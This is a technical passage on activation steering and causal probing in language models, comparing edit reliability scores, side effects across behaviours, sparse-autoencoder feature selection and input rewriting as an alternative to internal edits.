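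The difference between the average activations for the two sets also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model decline to answer less often, not more often. A sparse-autoencoder feature responded to unfamiliar names, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not make the model decline more often. The researchers trace these failures to a stronger signal that copies the unfamiliar name into the output. At layer 25, the model's prediction for the Norlandia question was the fragment "Nor", and removing the detecting direction barely changed it.

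Directions taken from the model's output weights worked better. The researchers built one from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and tilted it 15 degrees towards another built from words that begin a refusal. Adding the resulting direction raised the share of questions the model declined from 40% to 73% when the names were obviously invented, and from 13% to 60% when the invented names were more plausible. It also made the model wrongly decline one of 55 real questions. The two invented-name groups had only 30 questions each, so these percentages are rough.

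The same model usually puts code fences, the marks that set off a block of code, around JSON data. Adding just one direction, which separated runs with fences from runs without them, removed the fences in every test.

Galeone and colleagues had hoped to tell such cases apart by the angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the one that controls it. But when they found the two directions independently, the angle was close to 90 degrees for both code fences and invented names. The steering direction also detected code fences almost perfectly, while its AUC for invented names was only about 0.7. Finding the steering direction, however, requires trying the edit.

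### Defining thoroughness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed scores for the thoroughness and selectivity of an edit. Thoroughness, which they call completeness, is how fully the edit changes the target concept in the network. Selectivity is how far it leaves other concepts untouched. They measure both with validation probes, which they train separately from any probe the edit uses.

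Let P be a probe's probabilities for the possible values of a concept. The distance d between two such distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, which for a concept with two values is simply how far the probability moves. Then

thoroughness = 1 − d(P after the edit, intended P)

selectivity = 1 − d(P before the edit, P after the edit) / m

The first formula applies to the target concept and the second to another concept. Dividing by m, the largest possible change from the starting probabilities, keeps selectivity between 0 and 1.

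In the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door", an edit might be meant to make the subject plural. If the probe for the subject gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the edit, thoroughness is 0.9, because the intended probability is 1. If the probe for "keys", the noun nearer the verb, gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 before the edit and 0.32 after, the probability has changed by 0.48 out of a possible 0.8, or 60%, so selectivity is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

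Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.55

The ordinary average would be 0.65. A low score reduces the harmonic mean more than it reduces the ordinary average. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a thoroughness near 0, so its ordinary average would be about 0.5, but its reliability is near 0.

Erasure is meant to make the probe give every value the same probability. With two values, the probe can be at most 0.5 away from this, so Canby and colleagues double the distance before subtracting it from 1.

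### Which kinds of edit were reliable

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, a language model that fills gaps in sentences. The task was to choose the singular or plural form of a missing verb in sentences from Wikipedia. The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject, which determines the verb form in English. The other concept was the number of the noun just before the gap, when that noun was not the subject.

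The grammatical number of a subject tends to correlate with that of nearby nouns, so a probe for one could partly rely on the other. To prevent this, the researchers trained the validation probes on a sample in which the two were independent. These probes identified the subject's number correctly 99.4% of the time and the other noun's number 88.4% of the time.

The table gives each method's scores in BERT's final layer, at the edit strength where it was most reliable. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack train a small nonlinear network as a probe, then nudge the activations to make it predict the opposite grammatical number. AlterRep pushes activations across the boundaries of a series of linear probes. INLP and RLACE erase directions from the activations.

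| Method | Thoroughness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits were generally more thorough and less selective. The three nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. A direction that works well near the output may therefore poorly describe how earlier layers represent the same concept.

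AlterRep and INLP used the same linear probes, so the gap between their scores comes from how they edit the activations. AlterRep switches the subject's grammatical number, and the result corresponds to a real sentence, such as one with "boys" in place of "boy". INLP erases the number, and no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Canby and colleagues suggest that the validation probes, which were trained only on real sentences, do not transfer well to such activations. INLP's thoroughness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 0.83 on average. Some of that confidence may come from the probe rather than from information left in the activations, so the low scores for erasure may be partly a measurement problem.

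Without edits, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. For most edit strengths, it nearly always chose the other form after AlterRep's edits. More reliable edits generally changed more answers, largely because they were more thorough. We would expect this if BERT uses the subject's number, though the researchers do not claim that it does.

Later work found that the ranking does not carry over from one model to another. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) used the same scores and the same kind of sentences on two newer models, Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. AlterRep's reliability was 0.77 on Llama and 0.49 on Pythia, while FGSM's was 0.42 on Llama and 0.61 on Pythia. The paper's own method, HDMI, reached 0.87 on Llama and 0.89 on Pythia.

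HDMI edits activations without a probe, moving them in whatever direction raises the score of the desired word, such as "are", and lowers the score of the original, such as "is". In the last layer, this direction is the difference between the output weights of the two words. HDMI is therefore good for controlling a model but gives weaker evidence about how the model works, because such an edit would change the verb even if the model had no variable for the subject's number. HDMI also wasn't always the most selective method. On one family of sentences in Llama-3-8B, its selectivity was 0.47 and its reliability 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM.

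### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Two grammatical concepts are a narrow test of selectivity. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, depth of explanation and taking the initiative, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They made a steering vector for each behaviour and applied it at five strengths to 96 prompts. Another language model then scored every response on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. They measured side effects by how much one behaviour's score changed as the steering of another went from its lowest to its highest usable strength.

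In each model, about 50 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. Among these behaviours, steering one significantly changed between a third and a half of the others, depending on the model. The significant changes were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. A single pattern, whether answers became longer and more elaborate or shorter, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects.

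Only some of these changes count against an edit. A more concise answer almost has to explain less, and if we suppose that a cause has changed, its effects should change too. To judge selectivity, someone has to decide beforehand which behaviours should stay the same.

Many side effects were asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thorough answers made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made its answers less thorough. Of the pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

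Steering a model towards behaviour A can also raise behaviour B, even when steering towards B lowers A. This can happen because the direction added to steer towards a behaviour can differ from the direction that determines how strongly the model shows it. Suppose the first of two activations determines A, and the sum of the two determines B. Steering towards A adds (1, 0) to the activations, which raises both behaviours by 1. Steering towards B adds (−1, 2), which raises B by 1 but lowers A by 1.

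A common safety check measures the cosine of the angle between two steering vectors. The cosine is the same whichever vector comes first, so it cannot predict opposite effects. Ong and colleagues found that the cosine and similar measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

They therefore developed a forecast that needs only ordinary, unedited text. From this text they train a probe rⱼ for each behaviour at a later layer, and a matrix W that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where the edit will take place. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

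(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

For the 10% of side effects it ranked as largest, the forecast gave the right direction, up or down, 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecast was less useful for predicting the size of an effect. Some behaviours change easily whatever one steers, and ranking behaviours by how much they usually change identified the largest effects better than the forecast did.

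Across a whole set of side effects, the rank correlation between forecast and measurement was only 0.27 to 0.39, while repeated measurements correlated at 0.79 or more. To find the source of the error, the researchers carried out the edits and applied the same probes to the resulting activations. The correlation improved only slightly, to 0.27–0.45, so most of the error came from the probes. Thoroughness and selectivity scores based on probes may also be unreliable for this reason, although singular and plural are easier to probe for than conciseness.

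### Choosing cleaner features

Sparse-autoencoder features are supposed to allow more precise edits. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measures the stability and collateral spread of steering edits to 300 features in each of four models. Stability is 1 if an edit moves the model's output scores along the same line in every context, and lower if the line varies. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the edit's effect on the output.

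Duan then tried to predict which features would be "clean", meaning stable and with little collateral spread, from facts available before any edit. These included how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features, how often features are active together, and how strongly the direction affects output words. The table compares how features predicted to be clean and those predicted to be messy behaved in new contexts.

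| Model | Stability: clean | Stability: messy | Collateral: clean | Collateral: messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The predictions helped with both measures in GPT-2 small, only with stability in Pythia-70M, and only with collateral spread in the two larger models, though the benefit was tiny in Gemma. The most useful predictor differed between models, so a rule for choosing features that works in one model may fail in another. In the larger models, stability was only about 0.2 even for features ranked as clean. Adding the same vector changed the output scores quite differently across contexts, which makes it hard to give the edit one meaning.

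### Changing the network to reduce side effects

In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) change the part of the network that receives the edit, replacing one layer's feed-forward block with a wider network in which only a few features are active at a time. During training, they steer this replacement and reward a stronger target behaviour, no change in a protected behaviour under the same steering, and the original outputs when there is no steering. They then freeze the replacement and fit an ordinary steering vector on its features.

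The target behaviour was a preference for answers in which an AI accepts correction, and the protected behaviour was responding safely to harmful requests. On held-out test sets, Gemma-3-4B failed on the protected behaviour 11.4% of the time without steering, 42.5% when the original model was steered, and 14.4% when the model with the replacement was steered. Both steered models scored just under 80% on the target behaviour, compared with 77.1% without steering.

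In Gemma-3-12B, installing the replacement raised the score on the target behaviour from 73.2% to 78.2% before any steering. Steering then raised it to 84.1%, a gain of about 6 points. In the original model, steering added about 9 points, bringing the score to 82.0%. The method also protects only the behaviours that developers think to include in training. As with the networks that Laguna and colleagues tuned, the modified model's response to edits is little evidence of how the original model worked.

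### Asking for a particular answer

A steering vector can be made stronger without reaching a natural stopping point. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* describes a way to scale each edit by how far the model is from the requested answer. The researcher first lists the answers that a variable can produce. For a multiple-choice question with options labelled X, C, P and A, the variable is the position of the chosen option, and the list is those four labels. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each other label 0.05, rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 1 gives 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others.

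Training searches for a small subspace of the activations that encodes the position. It swaps the activations in this subspace between two questions and adjusts the subspace until the first question's probabilities match the second's, position by position. The method needs no answer key because the targets come from the model's own answers, right or wrong. In tests of swapping variables between prompts, it did about as well as distributed alignment search when both had the same data and training time.

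At the same time, training fits a matrix G that makes edits without a second question:

edit = G × (requested log-odds − current log-odds)

The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and that of a reference answer. Suppose there are two answers and the model currently gives the first a probability of 0.8, so its log-odds relative to the second are 1.39. Lowering the probability to 0.5 requires changing the log-odds by −1.39, and lowering it to 0.2 requires changing them by −2.77, so the second edit is twice as long. If the requested probabilities match the current ones, the method makes no edit. It also caps the edit's length at a high percentile of the changes that swaps between real prompts produce.

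When the subspace and controller were trained together, Gemma-2-2B gave the requested answer to multiple-choice questions 94.8% of the time. Adding the same kind of controller afterwards achieved 81.7% success in a subspace from distributed alignment search and 34.2% in a random subspace. Requests to change whether an addition carries a digit succeeded only 63.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. The advantage of training the subspace and controller together fits Galeone and colleagues' finding that reading and changing a behaviour are different problems.

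These success rates measure something similar to thoroughness, but they are based on the model's output instead of a probe. Selectivity needs a separate test, because later layers can spread the effects of an edit even when the edit changes only a small subspace.

### When later layers offset an edit

Later layers can also reduce an edit's effect. Suppose the answer is h + u, and a later layer computes u = 3 − 0.5h. Raising h by 2 lowers u by 1, so the answer rises by only 1.

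If the later layer also counteracts changes in h on real inputs, the edit is not misleading. A rise of 1 is then the correct total effect of h, since a causal intervention leaves all later mechanisms in place. Measuring the direct effect alone requires holding u fixed. But if later layers counteract the edit only because the edited activations are unusual, as Finlayson and colleagues' results suggest they sometimes do, the edit understates h's normal effect.

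*Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards a particular language, acknowledges that later layers may amplify, rotate or weaken its edits. Galeone and colleagues may have seen later layers weaken an edit. It made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma decline more questions about invented things, but its effect was suppressed in the 9-billion-parameter version. They did not trace the cause, so this is only weak evidence that larger models compensate more.

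An edit can fail in the same way when the model holds a second copy of the concept outside the edited subspace. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* trained the subspace on questions with letter labels, then tested it on questions with digit labels. Copying the position from a digit-labelled question into a letter-labelled one worked at least 92% of the time. Copying it into a digit-labelled question worked less than half the time, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly. The paper concludes that the model does not rely on this subspace alone when the labels are digits.

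Recording later activations can help show whether the network compensated for an edit or used a second copy of the information. Under compensation, some later activation changes in response to the edit and opposes it, whereas a second copy keeps its original value. The difference matters most for erasure, where an unchanged answer may mean that the network never used the concept or that it has the same information elsewhere.

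### Changing the text instead

The causal concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues measured by changing concepts in images, avoids internal edits altogether. For a yes-or-no concept c and a model f, it is

E[f(x) | do(c = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(c = 0)]

For a language model, changing the concept in the input x means rewriting the text.

Yeh and colleagues give an example in which adding a concept direction has a different effect from changing the concept itself. A model responds only to an animal's colour, and in its data 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. Suppose the first activation is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, the second is 1 for black and 0 for white, and the output equals the second. The average activations are then (1, 0.9) for dogs and (0, 0.1) for cats, so the steering vector for "dog" is (1, 0.8). Adding this vector to a white cat's activations raises the output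 from 0 to 0.8, whereas replacing the cat in the picture with a white dog leaves the output at 0. The internal edit fails because it isn't selective, as it changes the colour activation along with the one for species.

An internal edit and a change to the input agree if they give later layers the same activations, or activations whose differences don't affect the output. The outputs agreed in Galeone and colleagues' work on code fences, where telling the model not to use fences and adding the direction each removed them every time. In BERT, AlterRep's edits usually produced the verb form that changing "boy" to "boys" should produce. Editing the final layer is a fairly easy test of agreement, though, because little computation remains after the edit.

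If an internal edit and a rewritten text give different results, the rewrite may have changed more than intended. Rewriting a review to make it negative, for example, can also make it shorter or angrier. A rewritten text keeps the activations within their natural range and includes the step where the model detects the variable from the text, which an internal edit skips. But it changes every variable that depends on the text, so we cannot tell from it which of them caused the effect.

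Comparing steering with prompting could also help explain the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured. If prompting a model to be concise makes its explanations as shallow as steering does, conciseness itself probably causes the shallowness. A change that appears only under steering more likely comes from the steering vector.
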